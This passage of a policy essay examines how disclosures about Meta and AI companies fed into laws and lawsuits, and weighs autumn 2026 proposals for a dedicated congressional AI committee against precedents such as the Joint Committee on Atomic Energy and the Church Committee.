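The Kids Online Safety Act addresses many of the same issues, and the states got these terms while the Senate and House were still arguing over the bill's text. But the terms bind only Meta, so a rival app could keep every feature that Meta has promised to limit. The $17 billion was also only about one month of Meta's 2025 revenue.

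A leak can give prosecutors a reason to investigate, and once they sue, they can get more of the company's records through the court. Those records help prove what the company knew, which often decides whether a false statement was a mistake or a deception.

New Mexico took Meta to trial, and on 24 March 2026, after almost seven weeks, jurors found that the company had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about sexual exploitation on its platforms, as Newsday (2026) reported. They ordered it to pay $375 million. State law allows up to $5,000 for each willful violation, and the state had asked for more than $2 billion, according to KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026). Meta said it would appeal.

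Attorney General Raúl Torrez said after the verdict that executives had "disregarded warnings from their own employees". Former insiders contributed to the case, but New Mexico's investigators built much of it themselves by opening decoy accounts in children's names and recording what strangers sent them.

Private plaintiffs have also won. A day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a suit by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. It awarded her $6 million in total, a trivial sum for either company, but lawyers had chosen her case as a test for many similar ones.

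Litigation has been slow too. The settlement came almost five years after the first articles, and it leaves fewer public findings than a full trial would have. But the plaintiffs could sue without a committee chair's permission.

### Comparing the cases

For social media laws, the table measures the time to law from 13 September 2021, when the first articles on the Facebook documents appeared. For state AI laws, it starts from 4 June 2024, the date of the "right to warn" letter, and for New York City from 8 September 2026, when Coxon resigned. These starting points are debatable, since people were already concerned about social media and AI before then.

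| Measure | Bill already being drafted | Body with a duty to report | Unified party control | Demonstrated harm | Industry position | Time to law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act | Yes | Joint committee | Yes | Yes | Mixed | 25 months |
| Digital Services Act | Yes | Parliament's lead committee | No, but a broad coalition | Yes | Mixed | 13 months |
| SB 1047 | Yes | No | Yes | Little | Mostly opposed | Vetoed after 4 months |
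| SB 53 | No, but SB 1047 was a model | Governor's working group | Yes | Little | Divided | 16 months |
| RAISE Act | No | No | Yes | Little | Divided | 18 months |
| New York City package | No | No | Yes | Some, from the July break-in | Opposed to major parts | None after 3 months |
| Kids Online Safety Act | No | No | In some years, but never with 60 senators | Yes, though the cause is disputed | Divided | None after 62 months |

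Neither demonstrated harm nor industry opposition explains well why some bills became law and others stalled. California and New York regulated frontier AI mainly because of harm it might cause, while Congress has not enacted the Kids Online Safety Act, which bereaved parents have supported for years. Companies were divided over that bill, as they were over nearly everything that passed.

Unified control looks more useful, but only where a simple majority is enough to pass a bill. Democrats held the House, the Senate and the presidency when Haugen testified, but they still could not have ended a filibuster without Republican votes. In California and New York, the majority party needed only its own members' votes and the governor's approval.

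For the two fastest laws on social media, the executive branch had also written the bill and wanted it to pass. Haugen reached legislators in London and Brussels while they were choosing amendments by a deadline, whereas the senators she reached in Washington had not yet written their bill. Bodies with a duty to report helped in a similar way, because they had to turn evidence into recommendations by a deadline. One of them, California's working group, followed a bill that the governor had rejected and gave him a way to sign another.

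These patterns are only suggestive. Seven cases are too few to separate five possible causes, and most were included because they ended in law. The political scientist Barbara Geddes warned in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990) that if we study only successes, any feature they share will look like a cause, even if failures share it too. A fair test would start with a list of disclosures, including obscure ones, and count how many led to law. Nobody seems to have compiled such a list.

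### Cases that don't fit

SB 1047 is the strongest counterexample. It had a finished text, public support from insiders, and a legislature and governor of the same party, but the governor vetoed it.

Sophie Zhang, a former Facebook data scientist, found networks of fake accounts that politicians in several countries were using. She testified to the same British committee as Haugen, a week earlier. She also offered evidence to a committee of India's parliament about accounts linked to a member of the ruling party. The committee needed the speaker's permission to hear a witness from abroad, and she says the speaker never gave it. India's government had a majority and could easily have passed a law, but its control of parliament made the disclosure easier to ignore.

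A majority also doesn't guarantee a bill, even when ministers say they want one. Britain's Labour government took office in July 2024 with a very large majority and a promise to regulate the most powerful AI models. Insiders kept warning about these models, but by the end of 2025 the government had introduced no bill to regulate them.

Some laws have passed without much help from insiders. Australia's parliament voted in November 2024 to bar children under 16 from major social media platforms, about a week after the government introduced the bill. The Facebook documents were part of the background, but no new disclosure set off the vote. Pressure from parents and state governments better explains it. Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024, before the "right to warn" letter, though it replaced that law with a milder one two years later.

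## Would a dedicated committee on AI help?

Between September and early December 2026, five senators and a think tank proposed a dedicated congressional committee on AI. The idea predates the warnings that prompted these proposals. In July 2023, the Brennan Center's *Congress Is Woefully Unprepared to Regulate Tech* counted at least ten AI hearings since March, before eight committees or subcommittees, and called for one committee devoted to technology.

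A new committee could follow up on disclosures, a job nobody in Congress now has. Its powers would determine whether it could also bring a bill closer to a vote.

### What each kind of committee can do

| | Standing committee | Select committee | Joint committee | Task force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanence | Lasts until the chamber changes its rules | Usually temporary | Either | Usually ends with a report |
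| Subpoena power | Yes | If its founding resolution grants it | If its founding law or resolution grants it | No |
| Staff | Its own, permanent | Its own, for as long as it has a budget | Its own | Mostly borrowed from members' offices |
| Can send bills to the floor | Yes | Usually not | None of today's four can | No |

A committee's name is a poor guide to its powers. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, for example, is permanent and sends bills to the floor, although select committees are usually temporary. The resolution that creates a committee matters more, especially its rules on subpoenas. If the chair can issue subpoenas alone, the majority controls every inquiry, but if the senior member of the other party must agree, either party can block a subpoena.

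Some kinds of committee are also much easier to create. The House can set up a select committee by simple majority on its first day in January. In the Senate, opponents can filibuster the resolution, so Democrats would need some Republican votes. A joint committee needs the agreement of both chambers, though not the president's signature if they use a concurrent resolution. None of the six proposals is for a new standing committee, which is the hardest kind to create in the Senate because ending debate on a change to the standing rules takes two-thirds of those voting.

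Members can also organize without formal powers. Newsweek reported in December that Representatives George Whitesides, Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran were starting a bipartisan House caucus on AI safety. A caucus can help members agree on a bill, but it cannot compel testimony or hold a markup.

### The proposals of autumn 2026

| Proposal | Form | Main job | Could it send bills to the floor? |
|---|---|---|---|
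| Ruben Gallego, September | Senate select committee | Investigate and recommend legislation | No, it would make recommendations |
| Ben Ray Luján, 28 September | Senate select committee | Coordinate AI policy | Only if the Senate grants the power |
| John Hickenlooper, 19 November | Senate select committee | Help the Senate keep pace with AI | Only if the Senate grants the power |
| Chris Van Hollen, 23 November | Joint committee | Develop bipartisan legislation | Only if both chambers grant the power |
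| Center for American Progress, November | Joint select committee | Address the danger of automated AI research | Only if both chambers grant the power |
| Elissa Slotkin, 7 December | Joint committee | Legislate and oversee the industry | Yes |

Senator Gallego wrote to the Senate's two party leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wanted a committee with bipartisan leadership and subpoena power, starting in January, according to his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*. He argued that Congress does not have to settle experts' disagreements about timelines before it responds. That is a good argument for an inquiry, since an inquiry can produce some of the missing evidence. But he also gave the committee a long list of subjects, including jobs, elections, children, privacy and energy, and a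 temporary committee could easily spend all its time on hearings about them.

Luján also wrote to Thune and Schumer, arguing that Congress needed a dedicated panel to coordinate its work on AI (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). His office announced the letter in a release carried by Targeted News Service.

In a letter released by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026), he more tentatively suggested that the Senate "consider" a select committee with "power and resources" to complement the existing committees. He added that it would help position Democrats as the party Americans trust on AI. That may be good campaign advice, but Democrats would need some Republican votes to create the committee, and Republicans have little reason to support one with that purpose.

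Van Hollen replied to Hickenlooper with a three-part plan (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). He would move bipartisan AI bills through the Senate, create the joint committee, and strengthen oversight by existing committees. He would also revive the Office of Technology Assessment.

Slotkin (2026) called for the most powerful version, a joint committee "with full power to pass laws and conduct oversight of the industry". No committee can pass a law, so she presumably meant the power to write bills and report them to both chambers. Her model is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, created in 1946, according to *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026). She also wants an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models, which is much more divisive and could make Republicans suspicious of the committee.

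The proposal from the Center for American Progress, a think tank, has the narrowest purpose. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* presents the committee as a way to address automated AI research, in which AI systems build their successors. Focusing on a single subject would make it easier to finish a bill quickly.

A rival proposal would move the first stage out of Congress. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes a bipartisan commission with members from government and the private sector, and cites the 9/11 Commission as a precedent. Baird wants the new commission to work fast, but Congress created the 9/11 Commission fourteen months after the attacks, and it took another twenty months to report. Its report was still influential, and Congress reorganized the intelligence agencies within five months.

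### The dispute among Senate Democrats

By 20 November, Senate Democrats were debating how to set up guardrails quickly in the new Congress, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). The debate had become part of the party's leadership contest. Van Hollen announced on 12 November that he would challenge Schumer for majority leader, and Hickenlooper addressed his letter to both men.

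Schumer's side favors existing committees. His spokesperson told Giella that Schumer had worked for months with the incoming committee chairs on an AI agenda, so that Democrats could "hit the ground running" in January. Using existing committees avoids the weeks it takes to hire staff and agree on rules for a new one. It also keeps power with the chairs, whose support a leader needs.

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework for AI legislation in October that gives the federal government a role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). If she becomes chair, a new committee with power over AI bills would take over work she has already started.

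Van Hollen argues that the usual process is too slow. He also wants to change Senate procedure so that bills opposed by powerful companies cannot stall indefinitely, according to Popli (2026) in *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*. The procedural change addresses the main obstacle to AI bills more directly than his joint committee does, but it would be harder to get through the Senate.

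In a public count on 23 November, Schumer had 16 supporters and Van Hollen had six, including Slotkin. Three senators opposed Schumer but were uncommitted, and about 31 others were undecided or had unclear positions. Neither chamber appears to have agreed to create an AI committee by 7 December, when Slotkin was still calling for one.

### The Senate forums and the House task force

Congress has already tried two less formal bodies. In 2023 Senate Majority Leader Schumer and three other senators, two of them Republicans, organized nine "AI Insight Forums." Senators met privately with executives, researchers, union leaders and civil rights advocates between September and December. At the first forum, Schumer asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand.

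Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked Schumer in June 2023 to hold the meetings in public. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), they argue that the secrecy contributed to the later failure of bills on election deepfakes, high-risk AI and personal data, because the public never understood why the bills were needed. Schumer blamed Republicans for abandoning negotiations.

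Years of public hearings have not made the Kids Online Safety Act law, which is evidence against their explanation. But they are right that the Senate never released a full record of the discussions. Schumer's office published participants' written statements, but these do not show how executives answered follow-up questions, so a later committee cannot compare those answers with what the companies did.

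The forums led to the AI Working Group's roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2024. It called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development outside defense, and addressed much of its other advice to existing committees. The four senators had no committee of their own that could turn the advice into a bill. The roadmap also supported a federal privacy law, which the Center for American Progress' *Congress Must Go Beyond the AI Roadmap To Truly Protect Americans* called a key part of the task. Congress has not passed such a law, and there is no sign that it has met the spending target.

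The House created an AI task force in February 2024 with twelve members from each party, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu. Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress needed to "understand and plan for" both the promise and the complexity of AI, Fox News reported. The task force published its report, with 89 recommendations, on 17 December 2024.

Many of those recommendations were for Congress to support or keep watching something, so they could not become law in any clear sense. For example, CRA's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024), an account by a computing research group, includes a recommendation that Congress continue to monitor AI's impact on industries. The task force also adopted an "incremental approach" and preferred regulation sector by sector, according to Steptoe's *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task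 Force Report on Artificial Intelligence*. Those principles favor the existing committees over a dedicated one.

Nobody seems to have published an official count of how many of the 89 recommendations became law. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, on sexually explicit fakes, appears to be the only separate law that clearly carries one out. It fits the task force's advice on helping people harmed by synthetic content, but senators had introduced the bill six months before the report, so the task force did not originate it. Annual defense laws also contain AI provisions that overlap with some recommendations. But critics quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* pointed out that the defense bill from the year of the report passed in the same week, too soon for the report to have influenced it.

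The task force released its report with less than three weeks left in the 118th Congress, too late for members to turn it into a bill. The report also contained little about the risks AI insiders had been describing. The word "catastrophic" appeared only once in its 273 pages, in a footnote, according to the Center for AI Policy's *How Congress dropped the ball on AI safety* (2025).

The task force's most lasting effect may have been on its own members. Obernolte and Lieu later introduced the House version of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and Obernolte also wrote the most detailed federal AI draft of 2026. They might have done so anyway, since both already knew a lot about computing. Neither the forums nor the task force could issue a subpoena, hold a markup or check later what happened to their advice.

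### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Slotkin's model, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, had far more power. Congress created it in 1946, in the same law that put nuclear technology under a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. It had nine senators and nine representatives, and neither party could hold more than five of the nine seats from either chamber. Both chambers sent it their bills on atomic energy, and it could report the same text to each. The law also required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed".

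These powers let members build expertise. Chet Holifield, a California Democrat, served on the committee from 1946 until he retired in 1974. In *Government of the Atom* (1963), Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal described the committee as one of the most powerful in the history of Congress.

One episode shows how useful such a committee can be after a disclosure. In June 1956 the commission's safety advisers concluded that they lacked the evidence to be sure that a reactor planned near Detroit could run safely. The commission did not publish their report, but one of its members, Thomas Murray, told Congress about the advisers' doubts. The commission approved construction anyway. Clinton Anderson, the New Mexico Democrat who chaired the joint committee, then sponsored legislation requiring the advisers to review every application for a power reactor and making their reports public. It became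 law in September 1957, a little over a year after the disclosure.

The same law, the Price-Anderson Act, limited what the nuclear industry would have to pay after an accident. The joint committee wanted safer reactors, but it also wanted many more of them, and by the early 1970s critics regarded it as a promoter of the industry it oversaw. In the 1950s, though, the committee's Democrats wanted the government to build reactors itself, which private utilities opposed, so members were more loyal to nuclear power than to the companies. But a committee devoted to a technology can be as reluctant to hear bad news about it as one devoted to an industry.

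Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and gave the promotion and regulation of nuclear power to separate agencies. The House took away the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's power over bills in January 1977, and Congress abolished the committee later that year. Several ordinary committees divided its work.

The comparison with AI fails on access to information. The Atomic Energy Commission was a government agency that owned much of the technology and had to report to Congress. OpenAI and Anthropic are private companies with no general duty to do so. An AI committee with the same powers over bills would still have to request documents one inquiry at a time, unless Congress also passed a law requiring developers to keep the committee informed.

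### The intelligence committees

The intelligence committees began with a leak, which led the New York Times to report on 22 December 1974 that the Central Intelligence Agency had spied on Americans inside the United States. Five weeks later the Senate voted 82–4 to create a temporary select committee under Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat. The committee had a staff of about 150 and interviewed about 800 people in fifteen months. It had no power to report bills to the full Senate, and it recommended creating a permanent committee with that power.

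The Senate created that committee in May 1976, by 72 votes to 22, and the House set up its own the next year. To reduce conflict over jurisdiction, the Senate reserved eight of the fifteen seats for members of four committees that already dealt with intelligence. It also limited senators to eight years on the committee so that they would not grow too close to the agencies. But the limit made members leave just as they had learned the subject, and the Senate dropped it in 2004.

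Intelligence employees have a clearer route to Congress than employees of AI companies do. Under a 1998 law, an employee can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees.

In August 2019 an employee used this route to report President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. The acting director of national intelligence did not forward the complaint on time, so the inspector general told the House committee that it existed. The committee's chairman issued a subpoena four days later. The complaint was public by the end of September, and the House impeached Trump in December. The deadline helped even though the acting director missed it, because the delay gave the inspector general something specific to report. But the complaint accused a president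 whom the House majority opposed, and a committee might respond much more slowly to a complaint about a company that both parties like.

Secrecy is the intelligence committees' greatest weakness. For years their members knew that the National Security Agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon objected but could not tell the public what he knew. Congress ended the program in 2015, only after Edward Snowden, a contractor, made it public by leaking documents in June 2013.

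In 2004 the 9/11 Commission also called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional" and recommended either a joint committee modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy or one stronger committee in each chamber. Congress adopted many of the commission's ideas for reorganizing the executive branch but never adopted either committee option in full.

### Select committees that could not advance bills

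In 2007 Speaker Nancy Pelosi created a House select committee on energy and climate change, which could hold hearings and investigate but could not report bills. John Dingell, the Michigan Democrat who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee, had insisted on that limit and compared such committees to "feathers on a fish". Edward Markey, then a House member, chaired the select committee.

In June 2009 the House passed a climate bill that bore Markey's name. But the bill went through Energy and Commerce, where Markey also had a seat. House Democrats had by then replaced Dingell as chair of that committee with Henry Waxman of California, which probably did more for the bill than the select committee's hearings did. The Senate never voted on the bill, and the new Republican majority in the House closed the select committee in 2011.

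The House select committee on competition with China, created in January 2023, had more success, though it also had no power over bills. On 5 March 2024 its leaders introduced a bill to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 50–0 two days later. It became law on 24 April as part of a foreign aid package, 50 days after its introduction.

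The TikTok law shows that a select committee can get a bill passed if its leaders write one that a standing committee will take up at once and party leaders want to move. That bill had several unusual advantages, including a foreign target and a place in a spending package that had to pass. A bill aimed at most American AI companies would be harder to pass.

The House Select Committee on China has since moved into AI. On 20 November 2026, it and another committee's chairman published an investigation of Chinese AI models, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). Its website has a contact page for whistleblowers. The committee could therefore take a disclosure about an American developer's links to China, but not one about a safety test.

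### Turf, capture and delay

The most immediate obstacle is jurisdiction, which chairs rarely give up. After the 2001 attacks, the House created a committee on homeland security and later made it permanent, but other chairs kept much of their authority. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission counted 88 committees and subcommittees that oversaw the new Department of Homeland Security. An AI committee created the same way would be one more body writing to OpenAI, which has already received six letters about the July break-in.

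Reserving seats for members of existing committees, as the Senate intelligence committee does, would give Commerce, Judiciary and others some control over the new committee. Shared referral would also help, if a bill could move on without the second committee after a deadline. Both would make the chairs of existing committees less hostile to the new one, though a bill that several committees must approve can be blocked by any of them.

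Duplication is a milder version of the same problem. A new committee might repeat hearings that others have held, but it could also prevent this by keeping a shared record of questions and answers, which would support the coordination Luján emphasizes.

The risk of capture is harder to remove. According to Newsweek, Representative Thomas Massie complained on X that technology executives write the laws meant to regulate them and fund politicians through political committees. He was talking about Congress in general, but a single AI committee would give companies an obvious group of members to fund. In *Money in Exile* (2016), Eleanor Neff Powell and Justin Grimmer studied House members who lost committee assignments after their party lost seats in an election. Donations to them from the industries those committees oversaw fell sharply, which suggests that companies had been paying for access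 to the committee.

Spreading AI across a dozen committees makes each one less valuable to a donor, but it also leaves each with fewer people able to question a company's claims. The best protection is probably a permanent, nonpartisan staff and a charter limited to safety and oversight. The committee should not also be responsible for growing the American industry. Gallego's proposed study of how to set safeguards while keeping the country's lead in AI comes close to giving one committee both jobs.

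Whether a dedicated committee would delay action depends on how leaders use it. The China committee held its first hearing seven weeks after the House created it, so starting one does not have to take long. The greater danger is that leaders will tell members to wait for the committee's report, as they could with a task force. Existing committees can avoid this delay by continuing to mark up bills while the new committee works. A report due by the end of 2027 would also leave a full year to act before the 120th Congress ends, which the House task force's report did not do in its own Congress.

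An AI committee would need some closed sessions to discuss unrepaired security flaws. But Hickok and Rotenberg point out that the 9/11 Commission held public hearings even though it dealt with national security. An AI committee could follow that example by questioning executives in public about their decisions and in private about the flaws, then publishing what it safely can.

### Which bottlenecks would each proposal ease?

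The ratings below are judgments based on these precedents, and they assume that Congress funds each body properly.

| Proposal | Control of the agenda | Technical staff | Lobbying | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallego | Little | Some | Little | Much, but only while it lasts |
| Luján | Little | Some | Little | Some, by coordinating inquiries |
| Hickenlooper | Little | Some | Little | Some |
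| Van Hollen | Some, mostly from his changes to Senate procedure | Much, with a revived technology office | Little | Some |
| Center for American Progress | Little, unless its bill gets a guaranteed vote | Some | Little | Some, on one danger |
| Slotkin | Some, at the committee stage | Much | Could make it worse | Much |
| Baird's commission | Little | Much, but temporary | Little | None after its report |

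The bills that have stalled since 2021 are a rough test of whether a dedicated committee would help. One of them, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, is still in the Senate's labor committee. An AI committee with power over bills, such as Slotkin's, could have taken it up, but only if its charter covered employment at AI companies. Otherwise the parliamentarian would probably still send the bill to the labor committee.

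None of the proposed committees would have helped much with the GUARD Act, which is already out of committee and waiting for time on the Senate floor. Nor would they have helped much with the Kids Online Safety Act in 2022 and 2024, when leaders declined to schedule votes. A committee's work ends before a bill reaches the floor, and even the old atomic energy committee could not force either chamber to vote.

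Congress has occasionally given a joint committee's bill a guaranteed vote. In 2011 it created a joint select committee on the federal deficit, with six members from each party. If a majority agreed on a bill, both chambers had to vote on it by a fixed date, without amendments or a Senate filibuster. The members never agreed, so there was no vote. A joint select committee on automated AI research could use the same rule, and this design would do more about agenda control than any of the others. Creating it would require a law, and therefore probably Trump's signature, and its members would still have to settle the dispute over preemption.

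Gallego's version would be nearly as useful as Slotkin's for following up on disclosures, and it would be easier to create. A select committee with subpoena power could have asked for OpenAI's logs in July, compared the company's answers to different members, and questioned the two employees who reportedly warned executives. Bipartisan leadership would also protect an inquiry when control of the chamber changes, though it would let either party block a subpoena. None of the senators has publicly proposed requiring the committee to log disclosures, reply to the people who make them, or report what it did. Without these requirements, a new committee could ignore a warning as easily as existing committees can.

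The Senate began with the Church Committee, a temporary body with a large staff and one clear task, and created a permanent committee with power over bills only after the Church Committee had shown what was needed. Congress could follow the same order with AI, starting with a select committee on the July break-in and the warnings before it. If Senate Republicans filibuster the resolution, the House could create its own committee in January.
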